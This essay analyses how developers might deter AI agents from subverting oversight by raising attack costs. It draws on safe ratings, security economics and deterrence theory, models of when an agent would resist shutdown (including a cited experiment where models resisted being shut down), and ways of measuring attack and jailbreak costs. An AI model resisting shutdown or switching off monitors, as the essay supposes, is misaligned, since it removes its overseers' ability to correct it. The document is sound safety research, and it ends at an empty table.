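# Deterring AI agents by raising the cost of subversion while their capabilities grow

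## What it means to deter an attacker by cost

Deterrence by cost means protecting something by making an attack on it cost more than the attack is worth. Safe makers and military strategists have long used this approach, and computer scientists had adopted it by the 1970s. Developers now run AI agents, systems that pursue a task by acting on their own, and nobody can prove that a capable agent will never find a way around the people and programs that oversee it. Developers may still be able to raise the cost of trying. Whether that cost changes the agent's choice or only delays the attempt depends a good deal on how fast the agent's abilities grow.

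### Safes and the work factor

ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the US standard, rates safes in classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. "TL" stands for tool, and the number is the net working time in minutes for which the safe must withstand a tool attack, according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store. The trade doesn't treat these safes as unbreakable. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) points out that safes differ in how long they take to open, what resources that requires and what evidence it leaves.

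The best of these ratings are for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes, but the testers give the attacker every advantage, including the best equipment on the market and a laboratory to work in. Blaze notes that a container which the US government rates at zero minutes against force may take an hour or more to open in the field, and attract a lot of attention. A shopkeeper whose guard comes past every twenty minutes can use these ratings to choose a safe that should hold out between visits.

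The effort needed to break in also depends on how well the intruder has to hide it. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a US military guide, rates a Class 5 cabinet at ten minutes against forced entry, thirty minutes against covert entry (the kind whose traces an ordinary user would miss) and twenty hours against surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace. By these ratings, a spy who needs secrecy has to work 120 times as long as a thief who doesn't. Elsewhere the DoD Lock Program gives the figures in man-minutes and man-hours, which are better units because the ratings measure labour, and several people working together may finish faster than one.

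Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied this idea to computers. They advised comparing the cost of getting round a protection, in money, time or computation, with the resources of a likely attacker. They called that cost the work factor. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. An intruder typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days, working nonstop, to try them all. A computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on both the protection and the attacker, and a figure for it means little unless the attacker is specified.

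Saltzer and Schroeder warned that no one can calculate a work factor for many computer protections, because a systematic attack on them would never succeed. An intruder instead bypasses the protection, for example by waiting for the hardware to fail or finding a programming error, and no one can reliably estimate how long this will take. In a text for Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Blaze similarly complains that because people can estimate a cipher's work factor, they are tempted to quote it as if it measured the security of the whole system, when real attackers have "a richer menu of options".

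Safes have the same problem. A TL-30 rating covers only the door and front face, and a buyer who wants the body tested as well has to ask for TL-30X6. According to Blaze, most commercial safes also have locks that only a non-expert would find hard to open. Someone who has practised on the lock may be able to open the safe without leaving evidence, even if forcing it would take serious effort.

### Attackers who weigh gain against cost

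A work factor deters only an attacker who cares about cost. Security economics, the study of security as a matter of incentives, describes such a person as a rational attacker, who attacks only when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. For example, the blog Pluralistic says that a safe is good enough for contents worth $999,999.99 if a burglar would have to spend a million dollars on equipment, bribes and logistics to open it. The expected gain also depends on the chance of success. A burglar with a one-in-four chance of getting a million dollars should value the attempt at $250,000, so a defender can deter him by lowering his odds as well as by raising his costs.

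An attacker's costs include more than computation and money. Mallery, in *Overcoming Markets for Lemons in ICT Products and Services*, also counts expertise, the difficulty of planning, and the uncertainty and risk that the attacker has to bear. Mallery argues that the defender should aim to make the attacker's expected gain smaller than the attacker's investment. In Schaub's (2009) account, an adversary compares the expected value of defying a threat with the expected value of complying, so a full model of the choice also needs a term for what the attacker gets by complying.

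A defender has less to do against an attacker who can be deterred by cost than against the attacker in the traditional picture of computer security. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on financially motivated attackers, opens with that picture, in which Alice guards her resources and Mallory has a stock of possible attacks. If Mallory will try them all regardless of expense, Alice is safe only when she has blocked every one. If Mallory wants to make money, Alice can leave attacks open as long as each costs more than it earns. This must hold for every attack, because a single cheap one that she overlooks undoes all the money she spent on the others.

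The rational attacker is an idealisation. Some people misjudge the cost and attack anyway. Others value the prize so highly that no affordable barrier would deter them, or enjoy the challenge, in which case a harder lock may attract them more. The model is still useful, but a defender who relies on cost is making an assumption about the attacker's motives as well as the strength of the lock.

### Denial and punishment

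In military strategy, deterrence traditionally means dissuading an aggressor by convincing them that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023, *Beyond deterrence*). Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens a penalty that follows the act, most prominently nuclear retaliation. In deterrence by denial, the defender makes the attempt itself costly or likely to fail.

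Writers disagree about whether denial reduces an attacker's benefits or raises its costs. Schaub treats denial as reducing the benefits of defiance and reserves the word "costs" for punishment. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) includes in denial the costs that the defender imposes during the aggression, in the place where it occurs. A barrier that takes effort to cross fits this second usage better, since a burglar who makes the effort still gets everything inside. Timing is probably the easiest way to distinguish denial from punishment, because the burglar bears the costs of denial while breaking in and those of punishment later, if he is caught.

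Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial have different weaknesses. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita writes that punishment threatens more damage, but the defender is less likely to carry it out and the amount of damage is hard to calculate. Denial threatens less damage, but with more certainty, and the damage is easier to calculate. Zilincik and Sweijs add that denial does not depend on working out who was responsible, and that the forces meant to deter an attack can still defend against it if deterrence fails. These points also apply to overseeing an AI. To punish an AI, its overseers must notice what it did and still have it within reach, and an AI that has escaped oversight may have made both impossible.

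Snyder recognized that the line between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment is not perfectly sharp. A burglar alarm, for example, lowers the burglar's chance of success and also brings the police.

Snyder's other distinction, which Yamashita quotes, is between deterrence and defence. Defence reduces what an enemy is able to do, whereas deterrence influences what the enemy intends. A thick door does some of each, but it deters a burglar only through his beliefs about it. He will attack a thick door if he thinks it is plywood, though even a plywood door will send him home if he thinks it is steel. This is why The American Interest insists that the defender's capabilities have to be known.

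### Subversion by an AI agent

The attacker is an AI agent, and its target is the oversight that keeps its work in bounds, which includes monitoring programs, access limits and human reviewers. Subversion is any act by which an AI escapes, disables or misuses that oversight, such as switching off a monitor or using a reviewer's account to approve its own work. A barrier is any measure that makes subversion harder without making it impossible, such as requiring a second approval for sensitive actions.

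A goal-directed agent chooses its actions for the results it expects from them, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings. Deterrence depends on the agent choosing differently when it expects different results. If an AI breaks a rule because it misread an instruction, or out of a habit left over from training, making the violation harder gives it no reason to stop, because it was not weighing results. The barrier may still slow it down, but that is defence in Snyder's sense.

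Someone who has to show that such an agent is safe to use can argue either that subversion cannot succeed (a prevention-based argument) or that subversion is not worth its cost to the agent, under stated conditions and until a stated date (a cost-based argument). A prevention-based argument, like the one Alice can make when she has blocked every attack, needs no theory of what the agent is after. A cost-based argument makes a weaker claim, but for a very capable agent it may be the only one anybody can support. Its author must also say something about what the agent stands to gain, and people know far less about the goals of an AI than about the resale value of jewellery. Either argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

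A barrier that works on a goal-directed agent can deter it, so that it gives up the attempt, displace it, so that it picks another route or target, or delay it, so that it attacks later. Defenders find these effects hard to tell apart, because in each case they have recorded no successful attack on the barrier so far.

Making one target harder to attack can displace the attacker to another. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, explains denial with the example of securing a car. If cameras are in place and no valuables are on the seat, thieves are more likely to turn to easier targets. Mallery makes a similar point about computer networks, where intelligent adversaries move to the weakest attack surface. Displacement is a good result for the car's owner but a poor one for an AI developer, who has to protect all the targets. If a stronger monitor on one channel sends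 the agent to an unmonitored one, the developer is no safer unless the new route leads to something less valuable or makes the agent easier to catch.

### When the attacker grows

Most of the examples so far rest on the assumption that the attacker stays much the same. Blaze attributes the precision of safe ratings partly to the trade's long history and relatively stable technology. But he cautions that the ratings serve as approximate lower bounds only if no better tools or techniques appear, an assumption he calls "perhaps tenuous". Official approval of a safe can also expire. Under the DoD Lock Program's schedule, government containers and vault doors built before 1989 lose their approval on set dates between October 2024 and October 2035, some after as much as seventy years of service.

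AI developers have no such stable base to rate against. The four-letter password was the same for the typist and the computer, but the computer needed far less effort to guess it. Suppose that subverting some oversight would take an agent 100 units of effort, and that success would be worth 60 units to it. The agent has no reason to try. If its growing capability halves the effort required every year, the attempt becomes worthwhile in about nine months, even though the oversight hasn't changed and the developer has made no mistake. These figures are invented, but growing capability will weaken any barrier that relies on the effort needed to overcome it.

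The effort an attack requires can also fall suddenly. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* questions the usual assumption that attackers will eventually discover every feasible algorithm, and proposes treating their logical and programming ability as limited, along with their computing power. Many real defences depend on attackers' limited ability to find new methods. A route that nobody has thought of is, for practical purposes, impossible to use, but it can become easy on the day somebody thinks of it. An agent that becomes more inventive as well as faster weakens this protection too, and the defender may have no earlier measurement that would predict the drop.

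Growing capabilities also give the agent a reason to wait. An agent that expects to become more capable can postpone its attack, just as a burglar can leave a safe alone until a better drill goes on sale. A barrier that would have deterred an attacker with fixed capabilities then only delays this one. The developer can use the delay to strengthen the barrier or replace the agent, but any eventual attack will come from a stronger attacker. The developer can keep the agent deterred by strengthening the barrier as fast as the agent's growing capabilities make it easier to cross. If the barrier stays the same, the developer is relying on the agent being impatient, or on something removing the agent before the barrier becomes easy enough to cross.

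## Writing down what the agent gains and loses

A defender who wants to know whether a barrier will deter an agent has to estimate, at least roughly, how much the agent values each possible outcome. In the simplest model, the agent chooses once and cannot wait or try again.

### The one-shot choice

Let V be the prize, which is what successful subversion is worth to the agent, and let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the attempt fails, the agent suffers a loss L, for example because its overseers retrain it. The attempt itself costs C, whether or not it works. An agent that leaves its oversight alone expects B, the compliance value. With everything in the same units, the agent attacks if

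s·V − (1 − s)·L − C > B

Suppose the prize is worth 100, failure loses the agent 50 (L), making the attempt subtracts 10 (C), compliance is worth 20 (B) and the chance of success is 60% (s). Attacking is then worth 60 − 20 − 10 = 30, which is 10 more than complying, so the agent attacks. The defender could close that gap by raising C from 10 to 20 or B from 20 to 30. Raising L would also work, but it would have to go from 50 to 75, because the agent expects to suffer that loss only 40% of the time. The defender could instead cut s to about 53%. Each percentage point off s lowers the value of attacking by 1.5, because it removes 1 from the expected prize and adds 0.5 to the expected loss.

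A single barrier can change several of these variables. If sensitive actions need a second approval, the agent has more work, which raises C, and the second reviewer may refuse, which lowers s. Raising C and lowering s are both denial in Snyder's sense, whereas raising L is punishment. Raising B is neither, because it works by making compliance more rewarding.

L should include only what the agent loses by failing beyond B, the value of complying. An agent that fails and ends up with nothing has also given up B, but B is already on the other side of the inequality, so adding it to L would count that loss twice.

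### When the chance of failure matters

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applied the argument to AIs that might defeat humanity but couldn't count on it. Such an AI has less motive to start a conflict because it is less likely to win. Shulman compared what the AI expects from cooperation with what it expects from aggression, which could succeed or fail. He suggested building systems whose demands humans could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

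In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best alternative. He complains that writers on AI risk, himself included, have often shown that power would be useful to an AI without asking whether seeking it would be worthwhile overall. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants money she could spend only while on the run, how she feels about stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid arrest.

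Three of these considerations correspond to B, V and L. Her reluctance to steal, which Carlsmith calls inhibition, fits best under C, the attack cost, along with effort and equipment. An agent trained to dislike deception may therefore have a high attack cost even when the technical barrier is weak.

Suppose the job is worth $3 million to her and arrest would be as bad as losing $5 million. If the theft has an even chance of success, it is worth at most $2.5 million to her, so she stays, even without counting her scruples. With a 99% chance of success, it is worth $9.85 million. The prospect of arrest then takes only $50,000 off the value of the theft, so doubling the sentence would hardly affect her decision.

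Carlsmith calls this kind of case "easy" power-seeking, and argues that much of the classic literature assumes it. If an AI is almost sure to succeed, it can ignore the penalty for failure. If it also has many routes to success, it can probably find one that avoids its inhibitions. Even a slight advantage over compliance is then enough to make it attack. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if capabilities rose very fast. When success is less certain or the routes are few, the penalty and the inhibitions matter again, and a defender has more ways to deter the AI.

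These are the agent's own estimates, and Carlsmith's earlier post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that the AI judges its chances reasonably well. The agent must also care about results far enough in the future that it has time to use what it gains. If it cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes, it may not have time to benefit from stolen computing power.

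### What compliance is worth under threat of shutdown

B looks like the easiest quantity in the inequality to estimate because the developer decides how to treat a compliant agent, but it also depends on how long the agent expects that treatment to last. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that humans may shut down even if it does nothing wrong.

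Time in the model runs in steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 in each step that it works. It values a reward t steps away at γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. In each step humans shut the agent down with probability p, after which it earns nothing. A compliant agent therefore expects

B = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

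The agent can instead seize control. It then pays C once and earns no reward in that step, but from the next step on it earns 1 per step for ever, with no risk of shutdown. That stream is worth γ/(1 − γ), which plays the part of V. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, so s is 1 and L drops out. The agent attacks if C is below the critical cost

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the prize is worth 99 and compliance is worth 50.25, so C* is 48.75. The agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk per step. The table gives C* for other values of γ and p. Saklakov works out two cases, γ = 0.99 with p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 with p = 0.10, and the rest follow from the same formula.

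| Shutdown probability per step (p) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.001 | −0.9 | 8.0 | 499 |
| 0.01 | −0.2 | 48.75 | 908 |
| 0.10 | 3.7 | 89.8 | 989 |

Where C* is negative, the agent wouldn't attack even if attacking cost nothing. With no risk of shutdown, it would gain nothing by attacking and would waste a step.

The column for γ = 0.99 shows that overseers make an agent harder to deter when they raise the probability of shutting it down even if it complies. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% leaves the prize at 99 but cuts the compliance value from 50.25 to about 9.2. To deter the agent, a barrier must then reduce the agent's payoff by 89.8, over 80% more than before.

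A penalty that follows only an attempted attack belongs in L and makes attacking less attractive, while p is a risk the agent runs by behaving well. In practice the two can be hard to separate. If a monitor raises many false alarms and each one leads to a shutdown, the agent risks being shut down whatever it does. Replacing every model after a few months has a similar effect, at least on an agent that cares about continuing to work. An agent that expects its successor to pursue the same goal has less to lose, so Saklakov's assumption that shutdown is worth zero would be too low for it.

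Suspicious overseers could make an attack more likely. Suppose an attack costs 60, so that an agent with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 complies. If its overseers become suspicious and raise p to just 0.016, C* rises past 60 and the agent now prefers to attack, which would seem to confirm their suspicion. Saklakov keeps p fixed in the calculations, but notes that an agent expecting a human attack in effect faces a higher p, and suggests that humans could keep p low to avoid provoking an agent that would otherwise cooperate.

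Saklakov also models the situation as a game in which humans choose between trusting the agent and shutting it down first. If both sides know the agent would gain or break even by fighting, humans do better to shut it down first and no peaceful equilibrium exists, but peace can be an equilibrium if the agent would lose. This gives developers a reason to make what the agent would lose through subversion clear to everyone involved, including the people who can shut it down.

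### Why patient agents will pay more

At a shutdown risk of p = 1%, an agent with γ = 0.9 wouldn't attack even if it had to give up nothing to do so, while one with γ = 0.999 would give up as much as 908. The most an agent will give up is roughly a fraction p/(p + 1 − γ) of the prize. That fraction is half when the agent discounts the future by 1% per step and faces a 1% risk of shutdown. Both the prize and the fraction grow as the agent becomes more patient.

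Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. He assumes mainly that the agent can rank any two outcomes and that its rankings are consistent, without giving it a discount factor or supposing that it adds up rewards. He proves that an agent with even a little patience will, in some cases, accept a worse result now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

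His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts in the next step to finding 50 in this one. Suppose it also sees no value in an extra step in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find nothing now and 101 facts next than find 50 now and be switched off. So, if necessary, it will use all the resources that would have found those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

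Saklakov's formula estimates how much interference is worth to the agent, and Thornley's theorem doesn't. But the theorem assumes so little that a developer can't dismiss it on the grounds that real agents don't maximise discounted reward. Thornley thinks training agents to be impatient is a promising approach, but the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it is, and one with no patience at all would be almost useless. He ends by asking whether humans can keep what the agent would actually lose by interfering with the button above what it is willing to give up. A developer who relies on such losses to deter an agent has to answer the same question.

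### Do the theorems show that agents will resist?

Thornley proves two other results. The first is that a useful agent will often care how long its working life is. Suppose an agent can have a short or a long working life and find between zero and five facts in it, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and can rank every pair, it can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer either the shorter life or the longer one. The second result is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind, in itself, having tampered with the button.

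Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when a human asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's preference in two ways. The request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, so the agent expects to gain less by it. An agent that respects human wishes may also dislike defying the request, which adds to what it loses by resisting. To show that agents would resist even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, Thorstad argues, one must assume that they care very little about what humans want, and Thornley hasn't shown that they do.

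Thornley's best reply comes from his discussion of training agents not to tamper. Such an agent may have learned to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of. Or its aversion may be strong enough to prevent tampering in every training situation but too weak to prevent it when an unusually good opportunity comes later. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility. The same doubts apply to a respect for human wishes that an agent picks up without special training.

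Thorstad makes a good case that the theorems don't prove that capable agents will resist shutdown. But a developer who relies on deterrence has to show that a particular agent won't find subversion worthwhile, and can't count the agent's respect for human wishes as part of C without evidence of how strong that respect is. Thorstad's argument is also about agents on the verge of causing an existential catastrophe, and an agent that would stop at that point might still switch off a monitor to finish its work on time.

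The experiment that Thorstad examines most closely supports some caution on both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to accept shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Much of it may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than from the models weighing a gain against a loss. The three most capable models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

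### Counting goals is not the same as pricing an attack

Saklakov argues that almost any misaligned agent will gain by removing the threat of shutdown, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. He bases this claim on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered every way of reassigning an agent's rewards among the states it could reach, and proved that most of these assignments favour keeping options open. Shutdown closes off all options, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

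But the theorem doesn't show how high an attack cost an agent would accept to avoid shutdown. In Saklakov's table of examples, an agent with γ = 0.9, a 10% shutdown risk and an attack cost of 5 loses about 1.3 by attacking, so it wouldn't attack even though it would still prefer not to be shut down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more basically that counting possible rewards reveals little about a trained agent. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up as a robber. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there. If that seems absurd, the number of states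 an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the argument. They counted only reward functions that would have led the agent to perform optimally in training, and assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any of them. Thorstad replies that, under this assumption, training gives the agent no guidance in situations it didn't cover. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake.

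Thorstad is probably right that treating all these reward functions as equally likely is too strong an assumption. A weaker worry remains, because training may include few serious requests to shut down, and he accepts that more experience of them could improve safety. A developer can take the counting theorems as a reason to look for a motive to resist shutdown, but can't use them to estimate how strong that motive is.

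Another approach is to remove the agent's motive for subversion instead of outweighing it. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter working lives, while still doing well in whatever time they had. Such an agent should give up nothing to delay a shutdown. Thorstad objects that it will also pass up harmless ways of extending its work. In a simple grid game, it chose at random between a short run and a longer one in which it could have collected more coins. Developers would have to weigh this loss of performance against the burden of keeping a strong barrier in front of an agent that does care how long it runs.

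### What the shutdown model leaves out

Saklakov assumes that an attack is certain to succeed, which makes the agent look harder to deter than it may be. Suppose instead that an attack can fail, that failure leaves the agent with nothing, and that trying has no cost. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the agent then needs a success chance of about 51% before it will attack, because compliance is already worth 50.25 out of a possible 99. At p = 0.10, it needs only about 9%. Threatening a compliant agent therefore makes it willing to attack at lower odds of success, as well as to accept a higher cost.

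Another assumption works in the opposite direction. The model assumes that an agent that takes control keeps earning what it earned before and gains only safety from shutdown. A real agent might also gain computing power, money, or freedom from rules that slow it down. In the same example, if the agent earned 2 per step after taking control, the prize would be 198, and C* would be 98 even with no risk of shutdown. So promising never to switch off a compliant agent removes one motive for subversion but may leave a larger one.

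All of these figures are rough. Saklakov treats an advantage of less than 5% from attacking as insignificant, to allow for errors in the estimates, and admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Instead of allowing a small advantage, a cautious defender would want a cost well above C*, since a small error in γ can change C* a lot.

The model also holds the attack cost fixed, so the agent does best to attack either at once or never. Saklakov notes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made an attack more likely to succeed or less costly, for instance because the agent was growing more capable.

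## Measuring what an attack costs

Saklakov's formula estimates how much subversion must cost to deter a particular agent. A developer then has to find out whether it does cost that much. Security researchers have measured the cost of attacks in dollars, points, hours, computation and tokens, and all of these measures can make a system look harder to attack than it is.

### The price of an exploit

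*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. If most people would need $1 million but one person could do it for $500, the cost to break is $500.

Schechter proposed measuring this cost with rewards. If a company offers $5,000 for an exploit against its product and a tester submits one, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit at the same price. To find a lower bound, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. If the reward is $20,000 by then, the company can claim that breaking its product costs at least that much. It can save money by starting low and raising the reward gradually, since a tester who holds out for more may lose the sale to someone who finds the same flaw.

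Deterrence depends on the lower bound on an attack's cost, which has weaker evidence behind it than the upper bound. Treating an unclaimed reward as a lower bound assumes that everyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward has heard about the offer and would rather claim it than use the flaw. An AI agent that has found a way past its monitor and wants to use it has a reason to keep quiet. An unclaimed reward is therefore much weaker evidence about the agent than about the people who might have claimed it.

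### Points and hours

Most ways of subverting an AI's oversight have no market price. Certification laboratories face the same problem with secure chips, so they rate attacks with points. Under the evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying security products, a developer states how capable an attacker the product should resist: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. Evaluators then look for attacks and score the effort each one takes, based on elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment.

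The version for smartcards scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a document from the EU's certification scheme, assumes that the first attacker writes a script and somebody else follows it. Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that extracts a secret key from a chip. Finding the attack scored 17 points: 3 for taking up to a month, 5 for needing an expert, 6 for needing closely held information and 3 for specialised equipment. Repeating it added 9, because a less skilled person could do it within a day using public information, for a total of 26. On the smartcard scale reproduced in O'Donoghue's *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026), a chip whose easiest attack scores between 25 and 30 resists attackers of Moderate potential.

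These points aren't proportional to effort. In ENISA's table, finding an attack within a day earns 1 point for time and finding it within a month earns 3. A barrier that made the search thirty times longer might add only two points to the total, so a developer can't work out a barrier multiplier (M, the factor by which a measure raises the attack cost) by comparing scores. The scores are also open to negotiation, since the developer can challenge the laboratory's figures. If the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

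O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, complains that evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for, because they have few alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks and barely considers attacks that combine several flaws. O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on a phone's secure area that used four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 points to find, or 24 to 32 in total. But ENISA has evaluators score the whole path once, so the expert and the equipment would count only once and the total would probably be much lower. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic under the elapsed time factor. An agent could disrupt the scoring of other factors too, since a model that supplies expertise also saves time.

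A simpler measure is the number of hours that skilled testers, often called a red team, need to break through the defenses. ENISA suggests about three person-months to test a new chip from scratch, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. Evaluators who complete only part of an attack may estimate how long the whole attack would take, but they have to justify any extrapolation with measurements.

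Red-team hours are easy to understand, and a developer can measure them for a monitor as easily as for a chip, but they depend heavily on the team. If good testers get past a monitor in forty hours, a better team might need four. If they fail after three months, the developer knows only that the attack would take those people, with those tools, more than three months. An AI that can run a thousand copies of itself may also finish in an afternoon what would take one person several months.

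### Simulating the attacker's choice

None of these measures includes the attacker's own preferences. LeMay, Ford and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, simulated an attacker who weighs cost against payoff and the risk of detection. An analyst first draws a map of possible attack steps, and gives each one a duration, a cost, a chance of success and a chance of detection. The analyst then describes an attacker by skills, starting access, goals and three weights. The simulated attacker scores each available step as

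attractiveness = w_C·U_C + w_P·U_P + w_D·U_D

where the weights w show how much the attacker cares about cost, payoff and detection. Each U is a score from 0 to 1, and is higher when the step is cheaper, more profitable or harder to detect. The attacker looks a set number of steps ahead and takes the best one. One option is always to do nothing, so the model can represent deterrence directly.

LeMay and colleagues tried this on two designs for an industrial control system. The second design added a buffer network between the company's office computers and its control equipment. They ran five attackers, each planning four steps ahead, against both designs.

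| Attacker | Cost weight | Payoff weight | Detection weight | What the barrier changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | The attack took longer |
| Lone hacker | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The hacker did nothing |
| Terrorist organisation | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Nothing: its target lay on another path |
| Disgruntled employee | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | The employee lacked the skill to continue |
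| Disgruntled administrator | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Nothing |

The same barrier deterred the hacker, delayed the nation-state and stopped the employee. The employee and the administrator had identical weights and differed only in their skills. The barrier deterred neither the administrator nor the nation-state. An AI agent working inside a company may resemble both, with an administrator's access and, if someone else pays for its computation, a nation-state's indifference to cost.

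ADVISE makes an analyst's assumptions explicit, which is useful when people disagree about them. But the weights are also assumptions, and the simulation can only find attack routes that the analyst has drawn. An agent that plans ten steps ahead might also find an attack worthwhile when one that plans four steps ahead would not.

### Expected cost per success

Developers usually test an AI model's ability to attack by running it many times and reporting how often it succeeds. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article from Irregular, a company that runs such tests, argues that evaluators should also report the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If each run costs $50 and 1% succeed, the expected cost per success is $5,000. An attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 runs, for $3,450, and a 95% chance within 299, for about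 $15,000. Many criminals could afford that, so a 1% success rate may offer no protection.

One of Irregular's own challenges involved the misuse of a cryptographic scheme. A leading model solved it in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In a harder challenge, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The model succeeded more than twice as often on the harder challenge, but each success cost over four times as much. Irregular suggests treating both challenges as practically solved.

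Multiplying like this assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit* (Bilar 2026, writing as dyb) cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of known software flaws on a budget of $2 each, which paid for about one try. With thirty tries, at about $45 per flaw, it reproduced 66.7%. If every try on every flaw had a 28.9% chance of success, thirty tries would have reproduced practically all of them, so some flaws were evidently much harder for the model than others. Similarly, a 1% success rate could mean that every barrier gives way once in a hundred tries, in which case retrying helps, or that one barrier in a hundred gives way every time, in which case it doesn't.

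The attacker must also be able to keep trying. Irregular notes that cost matters less when a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes the route. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability q. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

s = p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), an attacker who has a 1% chance of being caught per failure succeeds before being caught about half the time, but only 9% of the time if that chance is 10%. A developer who reviews failed attempts can therefore make a low success rate protective, even if each attempt takes almost no effort.

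When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is far more informative than failure after $2. By standard statistics, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests an expected cost of at least about $3,300 per success, but only for that model using that approach.

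### Counting computation

Dollar prices for AI models change often, and an attack that needs one query may use far more computation than another that needs ten. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measured attacks on language models by the arithmetic operations they used. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it has been trained to refuse. For each text that a model processes, they estimated the computation as

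operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads and writes. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. The researchers added up the operations of every model involved in an attack, including one that judged whether it had worked.

They tested ten models with three kinds of attack on two sets of harmful requests, allowed up to ten queries per request, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The first attack used ready-made templates, the second had another model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third optimised the prompt using access to a model's internals. The table shows how much computation per request, in trillions of operations, each attack had used by the time it succeeded on half the requests in one set.

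| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
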